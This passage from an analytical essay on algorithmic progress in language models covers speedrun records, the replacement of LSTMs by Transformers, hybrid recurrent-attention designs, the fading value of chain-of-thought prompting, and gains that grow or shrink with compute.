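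Luck also affects which changes a search keeps. If none of 700 changes made any real difference and scores varied at random from run to run, a search that kept any change beating the best score so far would still keep about six. Retesting the whole set on a different model, as Karpathy did, protects the estimate of the joint gain from this error, but it doesn't show which of the 20 changes are worthless.

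The starting point also matters. Recursive ran its system on Karpathy's autoresearch task from two starting points and measured loss in bits per byte. Starting from Karpathy's initial code, the system reached 0.911. When it started from a plain Transformer with AdamW, it lowered the loss from 1.059 to 0.934, about level with the 0.937 that a community of people and AI agents had achieved. The design it built from the plain Transformer differed from the community's in several ways, so different sets of changes can give about the same performance, as we would expect if some are substitutes for others.

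### Removing what no longer helps

Finding out which older changes in a sequence of records have become useless or harmful requires testing them. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. The company used AI agents in a version of the contest that fixes the architecture and data and counts training steps instead of time. Over about 10,000 runs, the agents accumulated long lists of changes to the optimizer and schedule but rarely tried removing any.

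Prime Intellect then had the agents run leave-one-out tests to simplify the results. In the most thorough round, removing harmful components and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps, or 0.7%, and the final record was 2,930 steps. The harmful components had therefore added few steps, but all of them would have been on a list of changes that had once helped.

Later agents did more of this unprompted. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models in August 2026. The stronger models retested their components after each merge. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new form of normalisation had made them useless. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tested under an older recipe. Anthropic's Fable 5, which came closest to the best human result, ran out of single changes that helped and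 began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

According to Prime Intellect, the weaker models abandoned whole families of methods after a single bad run. Almost all the models came up with similar ideas, and the best ones were better at noticing when a change in the recipe had made an old idea worth trying again.

### Progress at a fixed model size

A 31-fold speedup in under two years is more than sixfold a year, but most of it came from applying existing research. The analysis that estimated how many operations each record used therefore spread the gain over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026. It found that efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year with model size and data held fixed. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP.

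The agreement is partly a coincidence. From 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8. Some speedrun changes may work only for this model and target, and the experiments may have missed some innovations. The speedrun also can't show when the gains became available, because an annual rate spreads the total evenly over seven years.

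Including better data would raise the estimate. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on one benchmark with perhaps a tenth of the tokens OpenAI used, which would bring the total gain to about 300-fold and the rate to about 2.2 times a year. Much of that tenfold saving may come from using the data better, since OpenAI probably repeated the same text many times. In the note that Willison quotes, Karpathy estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 fell 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5 times a year, but this includes cheaper hardware. If computation became about ten times cheaper, the remaining 60-fold reduction works out to 1.8 times a year.

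The gains mostly carry over to somewhat larger models. In January 2025, when the small model trained 15 times as fast as at the start, Jordan scaled the code up to a model the size of GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million parameters), which reached its own target 11.9 times as fast as Karpathy's version. A test at 1.5 billion parameters used the October 2024 code, which was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original on the small model. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on a benchmark at 40% of the cost of Karpathy's version.

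Some changes do seem to suit only one model size. *Modded-NanoGPT* says that methods which impose extra structure on the network, such as the softcap, are unlikely to work at scale. In a later record on the medium-sized model, contestants replaced the softcap with a different kind and removed 8-bit arithmetic from the output layer. The 8-bit arithmetic had helped set a record on the small model only three months earlier.

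## Replacement: what the Transformer made obsolete and what it kept

Speedrun contestants mostly changed one component at a time, whereas developers who moved from LSTMs to Transformers after 2017 replaced the core of the network. This made much of what researchers had learned about training LSTMs obsolete. But many older improvements worked just as well in Transformers, and some that disappeared have since returned in a different form. Which improvements carried over depended on how each network handles a sequence.

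### How the two networks read a sequence

An LSTM's running memory is a vector c. At token t, the network updates the memory and produces an output h:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ z_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here z_t is the new content, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate f controls how much old memory to keep, the input gate i controls how much new content to write, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory to pass on. Each gate is a vector with entries between 0 and 1. The network calculates the gates and the new content from the current token and the previous output, h_(t−1).

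Because each step of a recurrent network depends on the one before, the network can't start on token 100 until it has finished token 99, and a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once is idle most of the time. Training also has to trace errors back through the same chain of steps.

An attention layer has no running memory. It gives each token a query q, a key k and a value v, and its output is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens so far:

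y_t = Σ w_ts·v_s, with w_ts proportional to exp(q_t·k_s/√d)

The sum runs over every position s up to t, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer's output at one token doesn't depend on its output at earlier tokens, so in training the chips can process a whole passage at once. But the layer has to compare each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the passage length.

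Attention, the main ingredient of the Transformer, began as an addition to the recurrent architecture that the Transformer replaced. The best translation systems before the Transformer used it to connect a network that read the source sentence to one that wrote the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept the attention and removed the recurrence. The resulting model scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, over 2 points above the best earlier systems, and took much less time to train.

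### Which improvements survived

| Improvement from before the Transformer | What happened to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gate variants and forget-gate bias | Lost | Attention has no gated memory |
| Settings for truncated backpropagation | Lost | There is no chain of steps to cut |
| Dropout on recurrent weights | Lost | There are no recurrent weights |
| Attention | Kept | It replaced recurrence |
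| Tied embeddings, subword tokens, Adam | Kept | They don't depend on how the network combines tokens |
| Ordinary dropout | Kept, then dropped | Developers stopped repeating their training text |

Researchers put a lot of effort into the LSTM's gates. *LSTM* (2015), a comparison of cell designs, defines eight variants, most of which remove a gate or an activation function. One merges the input and forget gates, and another removes the "peepholes" that give the gates direct access to the memory. According to *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018), none of the variants significantly improved on the standard LSTM, although the forget gate was essential. The field therefore lost very little when the Transformer made these variants obsolete.

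The other losses are harder to value. Tracing errors back through thousands of steps takes too much memory, so developers of LSTMs traced them only within segments of a fixed number of tokens, a method called truncated backpropagation. Gundlach and colleagues used 32-token segments for their LSTM. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) introduced two refinements that Transformers don't need, varying the length of these segments and randomly switching off some of the recurrent weights.

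The improvements that carried over mostly concern the network's inputs and outputs or the way it learns. Gundlach and colleagues could give their LSTM and their Transformer the same tokenizer, tied embeddings, learning-rate schedule and optimizer, apart from Adam's running average of gradients. Subword tokens, which break rare words into common pieces, also predate the Transformer. Developers of LSTMs could use them too, so their benefit shouldn't be counted as part of the Transformer's gain. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) reports Transformer experiments that still used whole words, so *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, goes too far in suggesting that everyone was already using subword tokens when the Transformer appeared.

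An improvement can carry over to the Transformer and still lose most of its value as models grow. Tied embeddings use one table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them. One of the model sizes that Gundlach and colleagues trained has vectors of 64 numbers. With the GPT-2 vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table at that size holds 3.2 million parameters, which is most of the model, and a separate table for predictions would nearly double the model's size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and vectors of 12,288 numbers, so the table is only 0.35% of the model and tying saves almost nothing.

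### The decline of dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's values at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training data. It helped LSTMs a lot. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) reports a test perplexity of 114.5 without dropout and 78.4 with it, a fall in loss from 4.74 to 4.36. The experiment used the Penn Treebank, which has under a million words of training text, and one of the models went through it 39 times.

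The network without dropout had 200 units per layer and the best one with dropout had 1,500, so the comparison also includes a gain from size. Dropout and size were complements here, because without dropout a large network would have memorised such a small corpus.

Developers kept using dropout after they switched to Transformers, but at lower and lower rates. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline from 50% in 2012 to 30% in the original Transformer and 10% in GPT-2. The developers of LLaMA (2023) did not report using any. By then they had so much web text that they trained a model on most of it only once, and a model can hardly memorise text it is trained on once.

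Liu and colleagues tested this on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models trained without dropout had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Even using dropout for only the first 35% of training made the models worse. The researchers turned dropout back on when they later fine-tuned some of the models on a dataset small enough that they had to repeat it.

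Dropout also harms LSTMs when they train on fresh text. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM on web text with and without dropout, tuning the learning rate for both versions. It reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings that a well-known 2017 study recommended, and 5.9 without dropout. If we take the irreducible loss as 1.9 and extend their fitted LSTM curve down to such small models, removing dropout lowers the loss as much as multiplying compute by (4.6/4.0)^(1/0.067) ≈ 8.

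An analyst who compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM trained on web text using the LSTM's original dropout settings would credit the Transformer with a further factor of 8 that comes from having more text.

Dropout could also regain some of its value if developers run short of new text and start repeating what they have. *One Epoch Is All You Need* suggests using no dropout on the first pass through the data and raising the rate on each later pass.

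### The arithmetic of displacement

Suppose a plain version of an old architecture needs 240 units of compute to reach some loss. Researchers then find tweaks that together cut the compute needed by a factor of 4. A factor of 2 comes from tweaks that would work in any network, and the other factor of 2 comes from tweaks that work only in this one. Then someone invents an architecture that is 6 times as efficient as the plain version of the old one.

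| System | Compute needed | Gain over the plain old architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Old, plain | 240 | 1 |
| Old, with all its tweaks | 60 | 4 |
| New, plain | 40 | 6 |
| New, with the tweaks that can move | 20 | 12 |
| New, predicted by multiplying 4 and 6 | 10 | 24 |

The total gain is a factor of 6 × 2 = 12. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains gets 24, but nobody can build a system with that gain. A laboratory that already uses the tuned old architecture gains only a factor of 60/20 = 3 by switching to the new one.

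More generally, let g be the new architecture's gain over the plain old one, T the gain from the tweaks that can move and S the gain from those that can't. The total gain is g·T and the step over the tuned old system is g/S. Multiplying the published gains overstates the total by a factor of S. To avoid this, the forecaster can record the new architecture's gain over the tuned system it replaced, since 4 × 3 = 12. (The example treats g as constant, whereas the Transformer's real advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.)

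A better architecture can also lose at first. Until someone moves the movable tweaks across, its gain over the tuned old system is g/(T·S). If g were 3 instead of 6, the plain new architecture would need 80 units, compared with 60 for the tuned old one. Adding the movable tweaks would reduce its requirement to 40. If g were only 1.5, the new architecture would need 80 units even with those tweaks, and it would keep losing until researchers found new tweaks for it worth a factor of at least 1.33. A laboratory that compared the two systems only once, at the start, would reject the new architecture in both cases.

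In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) observed that each new machine translation architecture had arrived with modelling and training techniques that other architectures could also use. They applied several of these techniques to a recurrent model, and it outperformed the 2017 Transformer on two standard translation tasks. The Transformer still replaced recurrent models in the following years.

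A new architecture that loses to a tuned rival may need more work or may simply be no better, and one early comparison can't show which. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) tuned several recurrent designs automatically and found that the standard LSTM beat newer ones that had been reported to surpass it. Most of those newer designs never became important.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fall between the 6 and the 3 in the example. Both of their networks had the movable improvements. The LSTM had some of its own, including the forget-gate bias and a special initialization of the recurrent weights, but it lacked later refinements. They also found very little research on how to scale LSTMs up, whereas the field spent years finding good settings for large Transformers. Similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and any architecture that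 now competes with the Transformer has the same disadvantage of having been studied less.

### Recurrent networks return

Researchers have recently rebuilt recurrent networks with methods developed for Transformers. One example is the xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM. Its largest version uses only cells that can be processed in parallel during training, and alternates them with the feed-forward layers of a Transformer.

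In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared the xLSTM with a Llama 2-style Transformer in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest runs used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At every compute budget, the xLSTM had the lower loss. The best xLSTM was also larger than the best Transformer at the same budget, though the two were trained on about the same amount of text. Among the best models of each type, loss depended mainly on size, so Beck and colleagues suggest that the xLSTM has the lower loss because its recurrent step uses less compute than attention, which leaves more for the rest of the network.

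If the xLSTM's advantage comes from not comparing tokens with one another, it depends on the length of the passages. Those comparisons increase a Transformer's compute by a fraction of roughly s/(12d), where s is the passage length and d is the width of the network. Beck and colleagues mostly used passages of 8,192 tokens, for which the increase is 67% at a width of 1,024 and 17% at a width of 4,096. For the 128-token passages that Gundlach and colleagues used, it is only 4% at a width of 256. Beck and colleagues also trained both networks with a recipe adapted from the xLSTM's, which may have favoured the xLSTM. Many newer Transformers also use more efficient forms of attention than Llama 2 did.

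In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a way to train a more traditional LSTM in parallel. They treat the memory at all L tokens as the unknowns in a system of L equations. The method starts with a guess for all the values, corrects it by solving a linear approximation of the system, and repeats. Each correction takes about log₂ L steps when the chip works on all the tokens together, and three corrections were enough. The method ran up to 665 times as fast as processing the tokens one by one. To limit the computation needed for each correction, they had to simplify the recurrence so that the entries of the memory no longer affect one another directly.

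At about 7 billion parameters, an LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and a Transformer reached 9.55, a difference in loss of 0.04. Mamba2, a recurrent network whose memory update is linear, did best with 8.62. The LSTM had peephole connections and merged its input and forget gates, so two of the gate designs that seemed obsolete are back in use.

Danieli and colleagues took a modern Transformer, replaced its attention with LSTM cells, and added two components from Mamba that the Transformer in the comparison did not have. Most of this network dates from after 2017, and only the way it combines information across tokens comes from the LSTM, so the result doesn't show that the original LSTM was as good as a Transformer.

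### Mixing attention and recurrence

Many developers now combine attention and recurrence in one model. A common choice for the recurrent layers is Gated DeltaNet, whose memory is a matrix that stores values under keys. For each token, the layer scales down the whole memory by a learned factor, partly erases what it had stored under the token's key, and writes a new value there. The scaling does the job of the LSTM's forget gate. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), based on 72 trained models, lists this kind of controlled forgetting among the features that matter most in hybrids.

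In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative comparison, training Transformers, purely recurrent models and mixtures of the two on the same data with the same optimizer settings. In the mixture they chose, three Gated DeltaNet layers precede each attention layer. The scores below are losses in bits per byte, averaged over a set of easy benchmarks, so lower is better.

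| Architecture | 760 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Three Gated DeltaNet layers to one attention layer | 0.717 | 0.669 |

The mixture beats both pure forms, which suggests that attention and recurrence are complements. We can check this in the larger models by considering a switch from attention to recurrence in three-quarters of the layers. If the remaining quarter uses attention, the switch improves the score by 0.013, from the pure Transformer's 0.682 to 0.669. If the remaining quarter uses recurrence, the switch ends at 0.677. It would start from a model with recurrence in only a quarter of its layers, which is probably at least as good as the pure Transformer, since an even mixture also beat the Transformer. The switch would then gain at most 0.005. Using recurrence in most layers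 therefore improves the score more when the other layers use attention.

The differences are small, and the models vary slightly in their numbers of parameters, but a much larger run supports the same conclusion. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid closely modelled on Olmo 3, an existing Transformer. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer, so it used data about 1.5 and 2 times as efficiently. At the end of the main training run, it was still worse at programming and some question answering, but it caught up after further training on selected data.

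Tests on artificial tasks suggest why the two mechanisms work well together. The recurrent model could follow a long series of changes to a variable, but it became less able to retrieve items from a list as the list grew. The Transformer could retrieve one item from a long list but failed at following the changes. When a task required following the changes and then using the result to look something up, both pure models did badly on the harder versions and the hybrid was almost perfect.

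The hybrid could do this only if its recurrent layers could reverse the sign of part of their memory, an ability recently added to Gated DeltaNet. Without it, the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version fell to 57%, but its loss on ordinary text barely changed. The ability to combine the two skills may therefore not be what makes hybrids more efficient in practice.

In most other comparisons, hybrids also beat pure attention. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active per token), which outperformed full attention trained with the same recipe on every task tested. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports the same result from fitted scaling laws, with hybrids that had up to seven layers of linear attention (a close relative of recurrence) for each layer of full attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*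 is less favourable to hybrids. It found that the ratio of the two layer types hardly affected loss, although recall improved with more full attention. In *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), hybrids generally had a lower loss than pure models but processed text more slowly, so part of the gain disappears when we count time instead of operations.

Chen and colleagues had already found in 2018 that hybrids of recurrence and attention translated better than either alone. Developers probably passed over these hybrids because the recurrent networks of the time couldn't train in parallel. Linear recurrences can, which made it worthwhile to combine recurrence with attention at scale.

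Hybrids can also make improvements to the Transformer obsolete. For example, recurrent layers already read the tokens in order, so a hybrid may not need a position encoding. When Merrill and colleagues removed the rotary encoding from their hybrid late in training, it scored 85.0 on a test with 64,000-token passages. It scored 76.9 when they kept the encoding and stretched it with YaRN, and the original Transformer scored 70.9. On 4,000-token passages, the Transformer did best, and the hybrid did slightly worse without the encoding than with it.

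### A prompt that training absorbed

Replacement also affects techniques that developers apply after training. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to reason step by step in writing before it answers. In 2022, researchers at Google reported that this raised their largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 18% to 57%. Developers have since trained models to reason this way without being asked, so asking should now improve scores much less than it used to.

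Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much models still gain from chain-of-thought. They compared step-by-step answers with two kinds of direct answer. In the first, they asked the model for only its final answer. In the second, they wrote the start of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 tokens, so it had no room to reason. The difference matters because many models reason even when told not to. When asked for only the answer on GSM8K, 29 open models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time, and most of those longer answers contained reasoning.

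The most accurate model tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, step-by-step prompting raised its score by 2.7 percentage points over the answers it gave on request, but by 16.0 points over answers that were cut short.

Both figures come from leave-one-out tests. The model loses 2.7 points when the request to reason is removed, because it usually reasons anyway, and 16.0 when the reasoning itself is removed. Training has made the request nearly obsolete, but the reasoning it used to produce is still valuable. The share of long answers explains most of the difference. Without the request, Qwen4-Max still gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the request could change its behaviour on only about 21% of them. 21% of 16.0 is 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured.

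Few-shot prompting, in which the user shows the model several solved examples before the real question, is another old technique that has become harmful in some settings. When Ariel and colleagues showed the open models five GSM8K questions with only their final answers, accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average. The models imitated the short answers, and the share of long answers dropped from 44% to 4%. When the models had no room to reason, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points compared with no examples. The examples still help a model that answers directly, but they also suppress the reasoning that later training added.

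## Gains that grow or shrink with compute

An improvement can become more or less valuable as developers train with more compute, even if the rest of the system stays the same. In small training runs, the Transformer is several times as efficient as the LSTM. Extrapolating the same measurements to large runs suggests that it is hundreds or thousands of times as efficient. The advantage of mixtures of experts also seems to grow with compute, while the benefit of filtering training text may eventually disappear.

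### LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on C4 with the same tokenizer. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, so that no run would stop too early to reach the best loss for its compute. For each architecture they tried eight learning rates at 11 widths in short trial runs, then fitted a rule that set the learning rate for the full runs.

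They took the lowest loss each architecture reached at every level of compute, C, from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law, K·C^(−a), to the remainder.

| Architecture | K | Scaling exponent *a* |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Most of the change in slope came with the original Transformer design, and the later components added little.

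The Modern Transformer's gain of 29 over the LSTM, at a loss of 4.4, already involves some extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, counting six operations per parameter per token, but the line fitted to the LSTM runs doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

The 95% confidence interval on the LSTM's exponent is only ±0.001, but it accounts only for scatter around the line, not for the effect of choices made in designing the experiment. If the LSTM's settings became less suitable as it grew, its line would be too shallow and the Transformer's advantage would seem to grow faster than it does. Gundlach and colleagues checked one such choice, using a single layer, and found that two layers did worse at every size.

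Earlier evidence on exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers had a steeper exponent than LSTMs, and a machine translation study that found little difference between Transformers and models that combine LSTM and Transformer parts. Recurrence alone is unlikely to explain a shallow slope, since the xLSTM, which is also recurrent, kept its advantage over a Transformer up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

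### Two ways to read the same gap

The gain function f, derived earlier, starts from a run with the old method, which has constants K₁ and a₁. If we start instead from a run with the new method, which has constants K₂ and a₂, and call its compute C, the old method needs C·g to match it:

K₁·(C·g)^(−a₁) = K₂·C^(−a₂), so g(C) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/a₁) · C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

For the LSTM and the Modern Transformer, f grows as C^0.28 and g as C^0.39. This difference in exponents matters a lot at compute budgets far from those in the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the budget of a notable model in 2023. We can put that budget and their rounded coefficients into both formulas.

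| Starting point | Loss reached | Compute the other architecture needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.21 | Transformer: 3.6 × 10^19 | about 365 |
| Transformer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.66 | LSTM: 4.7 × 10^25 | about 3,600 |

Both calculations are correct. They differ tenfold because they compare the architectures at different losses. The first gives the compute that a developer planning a large LSTM would save by using a Transformer instead. The second gives the compute that the developer of an existing Transformer would have needed to match it with an LSTM. Effective compute starts from the compute of an actual run, so it requires the second figure.

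Neither figure is precise. The published LSTM exponent has only three decimal places, so rounding alone could raise the figure of 3,600 by half or lower it by a third.

### Dividing compute between parameters and text

A gain can change with scale even when the architecture and optimizer stay the same. When developers moved from the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, they changed only the split of compute between parameters and text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change without training any models. They assumed that the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is true:

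L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Under the older advice, a developer with compute C would choose about N = (3.6 × 10^−6)·C^0.73 parameters and D = (4.6 × 10^4)·C^0.27 tokens. Substituting these into the formula gives a reducible loss of

R(C) = 28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.0756

With the best split, a developer needs about (5.4 × 10^19)/R^6.5 FLOP to reach the same reducible loss. The gain is C divided by that amount.

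| Compute (FLOP) | Older advice: parameters, tokens | Best split: parameters, tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million, 960 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6 |
| 6 × 10^18 | 180 million, 5.4 billion | 180 million, 5.5 billion | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18 |

The gain first falls and then rises because the older advice makes the model grow too quickly. Below 6 × 10^18 FLOP it gives a model that is too small, and its first penalty term is too large. As compute rises, that term shrinks quickly and the two splits meet. Beyond that point the model is too big for its text, and the second term shrinks so slowly that extra compute does less and less good. (Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simple power law for large budgets, but at 10^23 FLOP it gives a gain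 of 3.0 where the full formula gives 7.3.)

This calculation probably overstates what developers gained in practice, because they had not followed the older advice exactly. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Under the older advice, a model trained with the same compute would have had over 700 billion parameters. According to the formula, the best split has a gain of about 4 over Gopher's actual split, compared with 13 over the recommended one.

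The gain also depends on the starting point. The figure of 3.7 starts from a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP with the older split. If we start from a run of the same size with the best split, a developer using the older split would need about 9 × 10^22 FLOP to match it, a gain of 7.

### An extrapolated gain of 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results into a 3,360-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. Switching from the LSTM to a Transformer with the older split contributes a factor of 352, and the better split a factor of 3.7. These two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Mixture of experts adds a factor of 2, and the later Transformer components add a factor of about 1.3.

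Multiplying 352 by 3.7 gives a total gain of about 1,300 for the Retro Transformer over the LSTM. This total uses the second reading of the gap, which starts from the Transformer's compute. Calculated from the rounded coefficients, the gain is 1,400 under the second reading and only 230 under the first.

The largest runs in the experiment used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the lines about 100,000 times beyond the data. To see how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. For example, the LSTM's exponent might be 0.0605 or 0.0735 instead of 0.067. When they pivoted the line around the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient K fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is too wide to be a useful measure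 of uncertainty, because changing the exponent with K fixed also moves the line away from the measured losses.

Varying the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2, a range that covers most published estimates for similar text, changed the exponents and the total much less.

The paper's revision is another sign that the total is fragile. In the first version, the gain over the LSTM was 6.28 for a loss of 5.3 and 26 for a loss of 4.4, and the total was 6,930. The revised gains of 7.9 and 29 are slightly larger, but the extrapolated total is half as big. The share from scale-dependent changes stayed almost the same. In the first version, it was 89% for 2023 budgets and 91% for 2025 budgets, for which the total was 21,400.

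The available independent checks at large scale are poor. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain for the Transformer at 2017 budgets. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain from the original translation results, in which rival systems used about 23 and 52 times as much compute as Transformers of similar quality. Those rivals included ensembles of convolutional networks, so they were neither plain LSTMs nor the alternatives that needed the least compute. The comparison supports a gain in the tens by 2017, but it cannot confirm that the gain had reached the thousands by 2023.

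### Whether the other gains are constant

Gundlach and colleagues treat all the remaining gains as constant, which is a common simplification. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, fits a straight line between a model's capability and the logarithm of its training compute, and assumes that better algorithms shift the line without making it steeper. If the slope also changes, algorithmic progress yields larger gains at some levels of compute than at others. Testing whether the slope changes would require recent, well-made models trained with very different amounts of compute.

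The experiments suggest that the gain from a better optimizer stays constant as compute grows. A Transformer trained with SGD had almost the same scaling exponent as one trained with AdamW, although training with SGD was less stable.

The case is weaker for the later Transformer components. The Retro Transformer's exponent of 0.089 is close to the Modern Transformer's 0.093, but the difference exceeds the reported error. It implies that the gain grows by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. If that continued from 10^15 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the joint gain of 1.33 would roughly double. A difference of 0.004 could easily come from tuning, so it is a reason to doubt that the gain is constant, but not evidence that it doubles.

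*Rethinking LLM Advancement* set out to separate improvements that depend on large amounts of compute from those that help at any scale. It tested two compute-dependent changes, multi-query attention and sparse attention. In multi-query attention, all the attention heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when people use the model. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

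| Change | Expected to need scale? | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The first two changes did better in the larger model, as predicted. But the gains that were supposed to stay constant shrank, so the results don't support dividing improvements cleanly into two kinds. All four gains moved towards 1, which suggests a common cause. Models of both sizes were trained for 50,000 steps, so the larger model had less training text per parameter, and this could have changed the gains as much as size did.

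The reported losses also conflict with one of the gains. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the baseline's 3.542, but its reported gain is 0.96. A model that beats the baseline's loss within the same number of steps should have a gain above 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful when the model roughly doubled in size.

### Mixtures of experts

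Gundlach and colleagues took their gain of 2 for mixture of experts from earlier studies rather than their own experiments. Forethought argues that this figure is probably too low for large models, and that mixture of experts belongs with the scale-dependent improvements. Two sets of experiments support this, though their estimates of the gain differ.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and split between model and data change with compute, separately for mixtures of experts and for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. They then fitted a formula for the compute-equivalent gain of a mixture over a dense model:

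gain = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761·log C + granularity terms)

Here C is training compute, with the logarithm in base 10, and Â is the share of experts active on each token plus about 0.016. The granularity terms depend on how finely the designer divides the experts and don't change with compute. Since Â is less than 1, the gain grows as the exponent becomes more negative. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 0.047^(−0.0761), or about 1.26, when 3.1% of the experts are active, and by more when a smaller share is active.

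The formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, well beyond the budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP used to fit it. To test this, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a lower training loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, using about a seventh of the compute. This is much better evidence than an untested extrapolation, although it compares only one pair of models.

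In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues had earlier estimated a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP and over 40 beyond 10^25. The expert layers in their models had 64 times as many parameters as they used on each token. For a similar share of active experts, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives only around 5 at 10^20 FLOP.

The larger estimate depends on a doubtful extrapolation. Krajewski and colleagues fitted an irreducible loss of 0.47, while most other studies of web text put it between 1.7 and 2.0. At 5 × 10^25 FLOP their formula predicts a loss of 1.37, which is lower than any model could reach on similar text if those other studies are right. The finding that the gain grows with compute is more credible than the figure of 40.

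Clark and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, predicting that dense models would overtake mixtures of experts at very large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues trace the disagreement to the training data. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so the larger models were increasingly undertrained, and mixtures suffer more from short training. When the amount of text grows with the model, the mixture's advantage widens. Whether a gain grows or shrinks with scale can therefore depend on whether the training text increases along with the parameters.

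At very small compute budgets, mixtures can be worse than dense models. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) tested models with 10 million active parameters trained on 200 million tokens (about 1 × 10^16 FLOP) and models with 20 million trained on 400 million tokens (about 5 × 10^16 FLOP). The dense models beat every arrangement of experts. With more training, the mixtures won even at these sizes. In Sengupta's experiments, described earlier, a mixture was already the most valuable of five changes at about 10^17 FLOP.

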